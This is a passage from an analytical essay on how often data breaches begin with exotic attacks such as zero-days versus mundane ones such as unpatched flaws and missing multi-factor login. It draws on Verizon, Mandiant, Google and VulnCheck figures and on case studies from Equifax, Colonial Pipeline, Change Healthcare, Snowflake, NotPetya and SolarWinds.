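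Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, stayed hidden even longer. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications systems. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis. Such an intruder may take little data while it waits. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed, so breach counts may understate this kind of threat even after defenders discover it.

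### How the State Department found the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Discovery can also depend on a single customer's precautions. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes one case in unusual detail. The board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022, investigated how a Chinese espionage group called Storm-0558 read email hosted by Microsoft. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

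The technique was exotic. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every request. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and could make its own tokens without anybody's password. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for company and government accounts too.

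The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert monitored a log of access to individual emails, which Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal, but the department's security team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations. Without the premium licence, the custom alert and the decision to follow it up, the intrusion would have lasted longer, and perhaps nobody would have found it.

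Microsoft's investigators at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen credentials or a compromised device, and they took ten days to discover the forged tokens. If they had stopped at that assumption, an exotic attack could have entered the statistics as credential abuse. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses for how the group got the key, including theft by an insider and a secret quantum computer, but it still did not know the answer when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review nine months later. The start date is also uncertain because the logs went back only 30 days.

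### Hidden intrusions can be mundane

These cases show that some exotic attacks escape notice for a long time, but not that most hidden intrusions are exotic. Even in the invented example, where exotic breaches are one-sixth as likely to be counted, 360 of the 450 uncounted breaches are mundane.

There is also good evidence that patient intruders often use ordinary methods. Mandiant writes that sophisticated groups seeking long-term access "frequently prioritize stolen credentials" and rely on tools already present in the victim's network, saving custom malware for when they need it. This agrees with what Joyce said about the NSA's work. Mandiant also investigated North Koreans who had used false or stolen identities to get remote IT jobs and send their pay to the regime. Applying for a job requires no secret technique, yet their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage.

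Storm-0558 used mundane methods too. After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, the group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. Microsoft believes the key theft was connected to a 2021 intrusion that began with the compromised device of an engineer at a company it had acquired. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes, however, that Microsoft produced no specific evidence for the link.

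If concealment depends more on the attacker than on the technique, the exotic share needs a much smaller correction. Suppose that criminals carry out 800 of 1,000 breaches, 5% of them exotic, and spies carry out the other 200, 30% of them exotic. The true exotic share is again 10%. If 60% of the criminals' breaches and 10% of the spies' enter the dataset, regardless of technique, it contains 500 breaches, 30 of them exotic. The observed share is 6%, much closer to the true share than the 1.8% in the earlier example.

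A weakness of this reply is that the evidence for mundane methods often comes from what investigators can still see. In a BRICKSTORM case with only 90 days of logs, investigators would see an intruder using valid credentials but not how the intruder first reached the appliance, which may have been through a secret flaw. Mandiant has separately linked UNC6201 to a zero-day in a Dell data-recovery product, so at least some of the group's activity involved exotic means.

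## How often attackers use zero-days and how often known flaws

Verizon's 31% figure for exploited vulnerabilities combines mundane attacks on flaws that already had a patch with exotic attacks that used zero-days. Verizon doesn't give the split, although the case that most attacks are mundane depends on it. Researchers have counted zero-days and unpatched machines and measured how long attackers take to strike, and this data can at least narrow the range of possible splits.

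### Google's count of zero-days

Google's threat intelligence group publishes the most widely cited count of zero-days used by attackers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

These totals tend to rise gradually as researchers discover past attacks. Google's first count was 97 for 2023 (Stone and Sadowski, 2024, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*) and 75 for 2024 (ThaiCERT, 2025, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*). All 90 flaws in the 2025 count now have patches, so the count can't include a flaw that attackers are still using in secret.

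Google also counts flaws rather than attacks. Breaking into a modern phone can take three or more flaws used in sequence, and Google counts each one. A flaw used against a single phone adds as much to the total as one used against hundreds of companies.

In 2025, 47 of the zero-days were in products for end users, mainly operating systems. Enterprise products had 43, their highest number and share so far, including 21 in security and networking products. Only 14 zero-days affected edge devices, but Charrier and colleagues warn that this is probably an undercount, because most such devices can't run the software that would reveal an attack. They are similarly cautious about the fall in browsers' share to below 10%, because although browsers have become harder to attack, attackers have also become better at hiding.

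Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days to a type of user. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), 18 were definitely or probably used by commercial surveillance vendors, 15 by state espionage groups and nine by criminals. Surveillance vendors sell spyware, mostly to governments, and 2025 was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to them than to the states' own hackers. Google attributed at least ten of the 42 to groups linked to China, twice as many as in 2024.

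The vendors, who are the largest group of known zero-day users, concentrate on phones and browsers. Their targets are therefore mostly individuals, who would seldom appear in a dataset of company breaches. State groups matter more for such datasets, since just over half of the zero-days attributed to them were in edge devices and security appliances. Mandiant reports that one Chinese group, UNC5221, exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months in 2025.

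A zero-day requires secret knowledge but not always rare skill. Many of the enterprise flaws in Google's count were command injections, in which a product fails to check what a user types and runs it as an instruction. Charrier and colleagues call some of these "rudimentary avenues for initial access".

Some attacks also combine zero-days with flaws that vendors have already patched. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance. It got past the login through a flaw that SonicWall had patched in January 2025, then ran commands through another that the company had patched in March 2024 without announcing it. Only the last step, taking full control of the device, used a zero-day. Google had seen attackers use that zero-day only in combination with the flaw patched in March 2024, so installing that patch would have stopped this exploit before the last step.

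### How long known flaws stay open

The US agency CISA keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) to tell organisations which flaws attackers are using. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the KEV flaws that scanners found on their systems. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% untouched and fixed the rest on some machines but not others. A flaw patched on 99 of 100 affected servers counts as only partly fixed, so the 26% figure somewhat understates how much organisations patched.

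The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median covers only completed fixes, so it understates how long a typical KEV flaw stays open somewhere on the network.

Much of the decline came from a heavier workload. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11. In a larger dataset that counts each flaw on each machine separately, organisations closed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed this early fell from 17% to 12%. After 28 days, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% the year before.

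The share of vulnerability instances that organisations close within seven days of detection has barely changed in four years. Even at their best, they close only 30% to 40%, and Verizon suggests this may be close to a practical limit. If so, telling organisations to patch everything promptly is asking for something none has managed at scale, and which flaws they patch first matters more.

Attackers keep using old flaws. The KEV catalog listed 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and one of Verizon's research partners had detected exploitation activity against 991 of them in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 were under attack on an average of 96% of days. About 80% of these frequently attacked flaws had entered the public vulnerability database before 2024, so owners of affected systems had roughly two years to patch them.

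This is good evidence that attackers still use old flaws, but weaker evidence that those flaws cause most breaches. Attackers can automatically try an old exploit against the whole internet, and most of the machines they reach may be patched. Most flaws in the catalog are also old. CISA added only 245 in 2025, so one would expect older flaws to make up roughly as large a majority of the persistent group even if attackers ignored age.

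Verizon also used six years of data on about 1,000 flaws to model how likely attackers are to return to a flaw they have stopped using. The chance that they return within the next 30 days roughly halves after a month without an attack, then halves again at three months and again at around nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. An organisation that can't patch everything would therefore do better to start with the flaws attackers are using now, however old those flaws are.

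### Minus seven days and 29%

People often cite two statistics as proof that patching has become too slow to matter. One is Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the patch's release to the first known exploitation, so a negative number means that attackers, on average, exploited flaws before a patch was released.

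An average of this kind doesn't describe the typical flaw. If attackers exploit three flaws 70 days before the patch and seven flaws 20 days after it, the mean is −7 days, although defenders had nearly three weeks to patch most of the flaws. Conversely, Mandiant reported a mean of five days after the patch for 2023, although attackers had first used 97 of the 138 flaws it studied, or 70%, as zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The dates are also approximate because victims and vendors often don't disclose when exploitation began, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

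*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) is the source of the other statistic. It reports that attackers exploited about 29% of the flaws on a list kept by the security company VulnCheck on or before the day when each flaw's CVE record, the standard public entry for a vulnerability, was published. Garrity notes that not all of the same-day cases are zero-days. The figure is usually misstated as the share of KEV flaws that attackers exploit before disclosure, which wrongly implies that it excludes same-day cases and that the flaws come from CISA's catalog. VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's, with 884 flaws added in 2025.

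The date a CVE record is published only roughly indicates when a flaw was disclosed, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality was more complex (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). The publication date is a poor guide to when a patch was released. SonicWall silently patched a flaw in March 2024 without a CVE record, so an attack on that flaw a year later would have come before publication but long after the patch.

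Attackers also start exploiting many flaws long after publication. A later breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication for 320 of the 884 flaws (36%), a larger share than the headline figure of 29%.

The gap between Mandiant's 70% and VulnCheck's 29% probably comes more from which flaws each counted than from their different years and definitions. Mandiant studied only flaws disclosed in 2023, so it left out older flaws that attackers first exploited that year. VulnCheck includes every flaw with its first evidence of exploitation in the year, however old, and covers products from 518 vendors, including many plugins for the website software WordPress. Neither percentage measures how often attackers use zero-days in general.

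The same problem affects measures of speed. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports a median of five days in 2025 between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalog, while VulnCheck reports 120 days between publication and entry in its own list.

| Interval | Type of average | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first exploitation (Mandiant) | Mean | −7 days (estimate) |
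| Publication to entry in CISA's catalog (Rapid7) | Median | 5 days |
| Publication to entry in VulnCheck's list (VulnCheck) | Median | 120 days |

The available figures for 2026 cover only January to June. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in that period, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time to listing fell from 120 days to 80, so attackers seem to be using known flaws sooner. Six months is a short period, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces late. Google published its review of 2025 in March 2026, so its count for 2026 will probably not appear until 2027.

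### From flaws to breaches

If 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw and 29% of exploited flaws are zero-days, then about 9% of breaches begin with a zero-day. This calculation is useful for testing how much the answer depends on the inputs, but it isn't an estimate, because it treats VulnCheck's 29% as the zero-day share and assumes that every exploited flaw leads to the same number of breaches.

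The second assumption can easily be wrong by a wide margin. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, three of them as zero-days, so that zero-days make up 30% of the exploited flaws. If each zero-day has two victims and each known flaw has 20, zero-days account for 6 of 146 breaches, or 4%. If one of the zero-days has 300 victims instead of two, zero-days account for 304 of 444 breaches, or 68%.

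Attackers often keep using a zero-day flaw after its patch comes out, which lowers the share of breaches that involve zero-days. Mandiant's three most exploited flaws of 2025 all began as zero-days, but many of the attacks on them came later. At least four groups probably exploited the one in SAP NetWeaver, a business platform, before SAP released a patch in April, and six more did so afterwards. For the flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing platform, the numbers were at least two groups before the July patches and three after. So nine of these 15 uses were attacks on a known flaw, although both flaws appear in lists of zero-days.

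Mandiant's 70% for 2023 would put zero-days at about 22% of breaches instead of 9%, which affects whether most of Verizon's breaches are demonstrably mundane. Phishing, credential abuse and pretexting account for 35%. If zero-days account for 9%, known flaws add 22 points, for a total of 57%. If zero-days account for 22%, known flaws add only nine points, for a total of 44%. For most breaches to be mundane, at least six of the 34 points that Verizon's named methods leave unexplained would then have to be mundane too. That seems likely, given how common ordinary methods are everywhere else in the data. Most of the breaches Verizon counts therefore probably begin by mundane means, but the margin is much smaller than the slogan implies.

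### MOVEit and Oracle E-Business Suite

Criminals have also found a way to increase the share of breaches that involve zero-days. A spy who has a zero-day usually saves it for a few targets, because every use risks exposing it. An extortionist can instead use it against as many organisations as possible before anyone notices.

In the best-known case, in 2023, the extortion group Clop used a zero-day in MOVEit, a program that organisations use to exchange large files. Clop copied data at about the same time from a great many organisations that had little in common except that they used MOVEit. It then demanded money not to publish the data.

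The same brand reappeared in 2025 in an attack on Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. Charrier and colleagues found suspicious activity from 10 July and exploitation of a zero-day from as early as 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch. In late September the attackers began emailing executives, claiming to have stolen their organisations' data. According to The Record, hundreds of organisations received these emails. Many may have learned of the attack only from the ransom demand, too late for a patch to protect the stolen files.

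Mandiant attributes the Oracle campaign to a suspected branch of FIN11, the criminal group that has mostly used the Clop name. It considers the campaign typical of FIN11, which finds a zero-day in a widely used business application, steals data in bulk and sends extortion demands weeks later. Google saw FIN11 or related groups exploit zero-days in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

One such campaign can noticeably change a year's statistics. Mandiant encountered GOLDVEIN.JAVA, the program the attackers installed on Oracle servers, more often than any other malware in 2025, in 3.2% of its investigations. Exploits of all kinds accounted for 32% of the cases with a known way in, so this campaign alone may have made up about a tenth of the exploit cases.

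These cases suggest that organisations without unusual secrets also need to think about zero-days. A manufacturer that no intelligence service cares about could still lose its data because it ran a vulnerable file-transfer program. But few criminals use zero-days. Google attributed nine to financially motivated groups in 2025, five in 2024 and ten in 2023, and only two of the nine in 2025 were used in operations that led to ransomware. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks first became known through zero-day exploitation. It also found that known ransomware incidents involved only a small number of new flaws, so we can infer little about ransomware as a whole from the 56%.

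### Which flaws state-linked groups used

Counting campaigns instead of flaws avoids part of the problem. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) counts campaigns by advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled and patient intruders, most of them linked to governments. Two researchers independently read more than 500 public reports and recorded when each campaign began, how the attackers got in and which flaws they used. A third resolved disagreements. The dataset covers 352 campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and January 2020.

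The reports mentioned no software flaw in 190 of the campaigns (54%), most of which relied on targeted phishing. Of the 162 campaigns that used a flaw, 119 used only flaws already in the US government's public database. In the other 43, the attackers used at least one flaw before it was published. Those 43 make up 27% of the campaigns involving a flaw and 12% of the total.

Counting the same data by flaw gives a much higher figure. Attackers began using about 40% of the flaws before they were published. Di Tizio and colleagues warn that this is not the share of campaigns that nobody could have prevented, because other groups often reused the same flaws months later. Quoting the 40% as a share of attacks would overstate the use of unpublished flaws more than threefold.

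These counts support Joyce's account of how state hackers work. Undiscovered campaigns are missing here too. For 38 of the campaigns with no known flaw, the reports did not establish how the attackers got in, and some of those may have begun with a zero-day. A flaw can also be published before a patch is available, so updating may not have been able to prevent a few of the attacks on published flaws.

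Di Tizio and colleagues then tested how much updating sooner would have helped. For five common products, including Microsoft Office, Adobe's Acrobat Reader and Flash Player, they worked out which version an organisation would have had installed each month under different update policies. They counted a campaign as potentially successful if it exploited a flaw in that version. The reports usually gave only the month of an attack, so the researchers calculated each result twice, once assuming that the update came before the attack and once assuming that it came after.

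| Update policy | Campaigns that could have succeeded | Updates installed, 2008 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, immediately | 22% to 58% | 360 |
| Every update, after one month | 58% to 64% | 357 |
| Only after a flaw is published, with a one-month delay | 61% to 67% | 44 |
| Every update, after three months | 72% to 75% | 350 |
| Every update, after seven months | 86% to 88% | 337 |

Prompt patching would have blocked many of these campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with Mickens's view that nothing works against a state. Even an organisation that installed every update immediately, however, remained exposed to more than a fifth of these campaigns. If an organisation needed a month to test updates, updating only after a flaw was published gave it nearly the same protection as installing every update, for about an eighth of the work.

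The percentages are upper limits, because the model assumes that each campaign, once begun, continued until 2020. They also apply only to organisations that one of these groups attacked through these five products. Attacks have also changed since the data ends. Only seven of the 162 campaigns in the data that used a flaw got in through an application exposed to the internet, while most relied on an employee opening an infected document or something similar. Chinese groups now concentrate on firewalls and VPN gateways, and Mandiant notes that updating these can interrupt the whole network, so their owners often put it off.

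## Major breaches that began with a missing patch or a missing second login factor

Counts of flaws and campaigns show which methods attackers use, but little about what happens between the break-in and the damage. Official inquiries, sworn testimony and company filings describe much of that sequence for a few large breaches. They confirm that a mundane entry can lead to very serious harm. They also show that several things went wrong in each case, so a missing patch or second login factor is only part of the explanation.

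### Equifax, 2017

Equifax is one of the three major American credit reporting companies. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, reconstructed the company's breach in *Data Protection* (2018). On 8 March 2017, a US government team publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a server. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing. The theft began on 13 May, 66 days after the warning.

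Equifax had tried to patch the flaw. It sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the portal never received it. About a week later the company scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal.

The attackers searched other databases from the portal and found unencrypted usernames and passwords in a store of personal data. They used these logins to get beyond the three databases connected with the portal and into 48 unrelated ones, which was possible because Equifax had not separated its databases. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal operations required, and Equifax had set no limit that would have stopped them.

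The attackers then sent the data out in small encrypted batches. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but a digital certificate it needed had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through unchecked. An administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July and then noticed signs of the intrusion. By then the theft had gone on for about 76 days. Equifax counted 145.5 million affected Americans, and in March 2018 it found another 2.4 million whose names and partial driving licence details the attackers had taken.

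Patching at an ordinary pace might not have protected Equifax, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already installed a backdoor. If Equifax had patched in 43 days, the median Verizon found for KEV flaws in 2025, it would have closed the hole before the theft began, but nearly six weeks after outsiders first found it.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified under oath a month after the attack, in a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He said criminals from a group called DarkSide had apparently logged in through an old VPN profile that Colonial no longer meant anyone to use. The account had a complicated password but no second factor, although Colonial normally required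 a security token for remote access. Blount did not know how the criminals got the password. Penetration tests, in which experts try to break in with the company's permission, had not revealed the profile.

The intruders first logged in on 29 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, and on 7 May Colonial discovered that they had encrypted its business computers.

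A control-room supervisor shut the pipeline down because nobody could tell whether the intruders behind the ransomware had also reached the computers that operate it. Mandiant's investigators had found no evidence of this by the time of the hearing, but Blount said that finding out had probably taken days and that even a 1% chance justified the shutdown. The pipeline was down from Friday until the following Wednesday. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out.

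Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin the day after it discovered the attack, and the US government later recovered most of the bitcoin. The criminals' decryption tool worked imperfectly, and a month later Colonial was still restoring its finance systems. During the shutdown it ran small parts of the pipeline by hand, but Blount said many of the people in the industry who knew how to do this had retired. A company that could quickly rule out an intrusion into its control systems, or run everything manually, might have suffered the same attack without causing a fuel shortage.

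### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, gave Congress the company's account of the breach in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Citrix portal that let staff reach their desktops remotely and did not have MFA. They moved through the network by what Witty called more sophisticated means, copied data, and launched ransomware nine days after entering.

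UnitedHealth did not know how the criminals had got in, so it immediately cut off Change's data centres. Witty said this kept the attack from spreading to the rest of the company and the wider health system, but it also stopped services that much of American health care depended on. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the service could process claims again, but in early May the company's payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level.

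By then, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals. The sum shows how badly they needed cash, but it doesn't measure losses because it consisted of loans and early payments. In *Lawmakers grill UHG CEO hearings following Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024), the American Hospital Association called the attack the most consequential in the history of US health care. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* gave an early estimate that was too low, and UnitedHealth later put the number of people affected at about 190 million.

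UnitedHealth already required MFA everywhere, and Change's own experts had recommended it to the health care industry, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). HealthExec's *Breached Change Healthcare server lacked multifactor authentication, UnitedHealth CEO admits* quotes Witty's explanation that the server belonged to technology UnitedHealth had acquired and was still upgrading.

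### The Snowflake customer thefts, 2024

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. The thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that mostly came from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and other data from an infected computer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) traces the oldest of these passwords to an infection in November 2020, so that password still worked more than three years later. In several cases the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software.

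Mandiant found that the customers had not changed the exposed passwords, turned on MFA, or set up network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved locations (SiliconANGLE, 2024). According to TechTarget, at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had previously exposed credentials.

The thieves didn't need to move through a network as the Equifax attackers had, because these accounts led directly to large stores of data. They repeated the method on one customer after another. One of them, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to a conspiracy that compromised at least 165 organisations, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. A campaign that relies on stolen passwords can therefore raise Verizon's annual figures just as the mass zero-day thefts do.

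AT&T was among the victims. It disclosed in a regulatory filing (republished by Board Cybersecurity, 2024) that thieves had taken call and text records for nearly all its wireless customers, covering about six months of 2022 and one day in January 2023. The records included which numbers had been in contact, but not the content of calls or texts. AT&T learned of the thieves' claims on 19 April 2024, but the thieves kept copying records until 25 April. The company expected no material effect on its finances. The Justice Department put the losses of all the victim companies at more than $9.5 million, which excludes any harm to the 100 million or more people whose data the thieves took.

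An official quoted in the department's announcement described the case as a prosecution of "sophisticated cybercriminals", but Mandiant found no "particularly novel or sophisticated" tool or technique in the campaign. Mandiant's description better explains how the thefts worked. Snowflake has since made MFA mandatory on all accounts, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026), a report on another participant's sentencing.

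### WannaCry and Marks & Spencer

The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 spread by itself between Windows computers. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. The exploit code came from the NSA, whose tools a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April, which made them available to other attackers. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, but that managing their firewalls better would have protected them even without the patch.

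In April 2025 intruders got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer through impersonation, part of a wider shift towards deceiving people in real time. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the impersonation was sophisticated and involved a third party. According to press reports, the intruders persuaded a help desk to reset an employee's password. A second login factor offers little protection if the help desk will also replace it for a convincing caller. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and initially expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million.

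The scale of the disruption in these cases depended little on how sophisticated the method of entry was. Colonial carried nearly half of a region's fuel, and Change handled transactions for much of a national health system, so a breach at either could have caused similar disruption if the intruder had used a zero-day. These cases show that mundane attacks, not only exotic ones, can disrupt a country.

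### Choosing a root cause

Three of these companies already used the missing safeguard elsewhere. Equifax was patching Struts on other systems, Colonial used security tokens, and UnitedHealth required MFA. Each failed to apply its own rule to a particular system that it had overlooked or not yet upgraded. Telling such a company to find every system that accepts a login is more helpful than telling it to "use MFA", though it is a much bigger job.

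Picking out one failure as the root cause is also hard to justify. Equifax might have caught the thieves in May if its certificate had been working, and they might have reached three databases instead of 51 if the databases had been separated. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's conclusion that exposed credentials were the root cause in the Snowflake case, but one could equally blame the contractor's pirated software, the customer's security settings or Snowflake's decision to leave MFA optional. All of these contributed, and choosing between them is partly a judgement about who should have acted.

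Investigations of large breaches nearly always find several failures, partly because we mostly hear about the intrusions that no safeguard stopped. Suppose attackers enter 10,000 companies through an unpatched server, and each company has four further safeguards, any of which would prevent a major breach. If each safeguard fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, all four fail in 0.16% of cases (0.2⁴), which makes 16 major breaches. Investigators of those 16 will find five failures in each and correctly conclude that fixing any one of them would have prevented the breach. But they can't learn from those cases that the other 9,984 companies had the same unpatched server and avoided a major breach.

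These numbers are invented, and real failures are seldom independent. A company that loses track of its servers probably loses track of its certificates too, so its safeguards are more likely to fail together. But the selection problem remains. Equifax and Colonial are famous because the damage was so large, and we can't infer from them how often a missing patch or second login factor leads to comparable damage.

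Hindsight makes the decisive failure look more obvious than it was. At the Colonial hearing, Senator James Lankford referred to "a single vulnerability", but before the attack nobody at the company had known that the VPN profile was the vulnerability to worry about. Colonial had postponed a security review by the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security. Blount thought the review would probably not have found the profile, because it relied on a questionnaire. He had an interest in saying so, though the failure of the penetration tests gives his claim some support. Incomplete patching is also common among organisations that never make the news, so an unpatched server can't by itself explain why one company had a disastrous breach and another didn't.

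Much of the evidence comes from the victims. The Government Accountability Office examined documents from Equifax and its security consultant and interviewed company officials, but did not independently verify the company's controls. Equifax could reconstruct the attackers' commands from intact logs, so its account of what they did and in what order is more reliable than one based on memory, but its explanation of why the safeguards failed depends more on what its officials chose to disclose.

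Staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded that Equifax could have avoided the breach by acting in time, according to SecurityWeek. It is convincing that prompt patching would have blocked the route the attackers took, but less certain that it would have kept them out for good. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and attackers who wanted Equifax's data in particular might well have tried another route. DarkSide wanted money, so a second login factor at Colonial might have led it to attack an easier victim instead. The Snowflake thieves had even less reason to persist with a protected account, since they had passwords for so many others.

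## Sophisticated supply-chain intrusions

An attacker who breaks into a supplier can often reach many customers at once, because the customers already let the supplier install software on their machines or handle their data. The Snowflake thieves, by contrast, needed a working password for each customer they stole from. The best-known supply-chain intrusions are among the most elaborate on record, but most also relied on something ordinary, such as a stolen login or a missing patch.

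### How one compromise reaches many victims

Automatic updates are the most direct route for a supply-chain intrusion. A customer's machine regularly checks the supplier's server for new versions and installs what it receives, often with full administrator rights. Anyone who controls that server can run code on every machine that gets updates from it. In *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, Zorz (2026) describes an attacker who took over a security product's update system and used it to run code on nearly 3,000 servers.

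Tampered code can also spread less directly, through shared libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse. A large program may include hundreds of libraries, many written by volunteers, and each can depend on others, so a company may be running code from a project it has never heard of.

With an online service, the customer may not need to install anything. An attacker planted malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN, by exploiting a flaw in Optimizely's tool for testing different versions of a web page, according to *Malware spread through Optimizely hits 178 organizations, including BBC, CNN and Zoom* (Markovic, 2026). A supply-chain compromise can be entirely mundane. Hackers used leaked company credentials at the data-processing company Qubole to steal files and passwords from more than a dozen customers, according to *Over a Dozen Organizations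 Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

### NotPetya, 2017

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. Between April and June 2017, attackers put a backdoor into at least three of its updates. The backdoor collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers knew whose network they had entered. It received commands through M.E.Doc's update server, so its traffic looked like routine requests for new versions.

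On 27 June the attackers used this access to release NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand for $300 in bitcoin, but the identification code it showed each victim was random, so even the attackers could not have used it to recover the key to the files. US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

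NotPetya spread between computers by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched and that WannaCry had used a month earlier. It also copied logins from the memory of each infected computer and used them, with Windows' own administration tools, to get into others. Patching stopped only the first method. If an administrator had recently logged in to a single unpatched computer, NotPetya could use that login to wreck hundreds of patched ones.

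The tampered updates were exotic, but the rest of the operation was more familiar. Investigators found that the attackers had got into M.E.Doc's update server with an administrator's stolen credentials, and Ukrainian police said the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security. On many victims' networks, one administrator's login worked nearly everywhere.

According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odesa office, and had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs after NotPetya infected its network. Maersk lost every online copy of the database that controls who can log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server before NotPetya reached it.

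### SolarWinds, 2020

The attackers behind NotPetya hit everyone they could reach, but the SolarWinds intruders, whom the US government identifies as Russia's foreign intelligence service, attacked only some of the organisations they could reach. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The intruders had been inside the company since 2019 and tested their method with harmless code before using it.

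The attackers put an implant, later named SUNSPOT, on the server that turns Orion's source code into a finished program. When a build of Orion began, SUNSPOT swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original when the build ended. The attackers left the stored source code alone, since a programmer might have noticed a change. SolarWinds signed the finished program with its own digital certificate, so a customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

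The tampered updates began going out in March 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then checked for security tools that might detect it. If it found none, it sent the attackers the name of the victim's network, disguised as part of an ordinary internet address lookup. The attackers then chose which victims to pursue.

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a tampered version of its Orion software. In February 2021 the White House said that the attackers had exploited about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Counts of the victims could therefore differ by a factor of more than 150, depending on whether they include every customer that installed the tampered version or only those the attackers exploited. Verizon would count as breaches only the cases with confirmed data theft.

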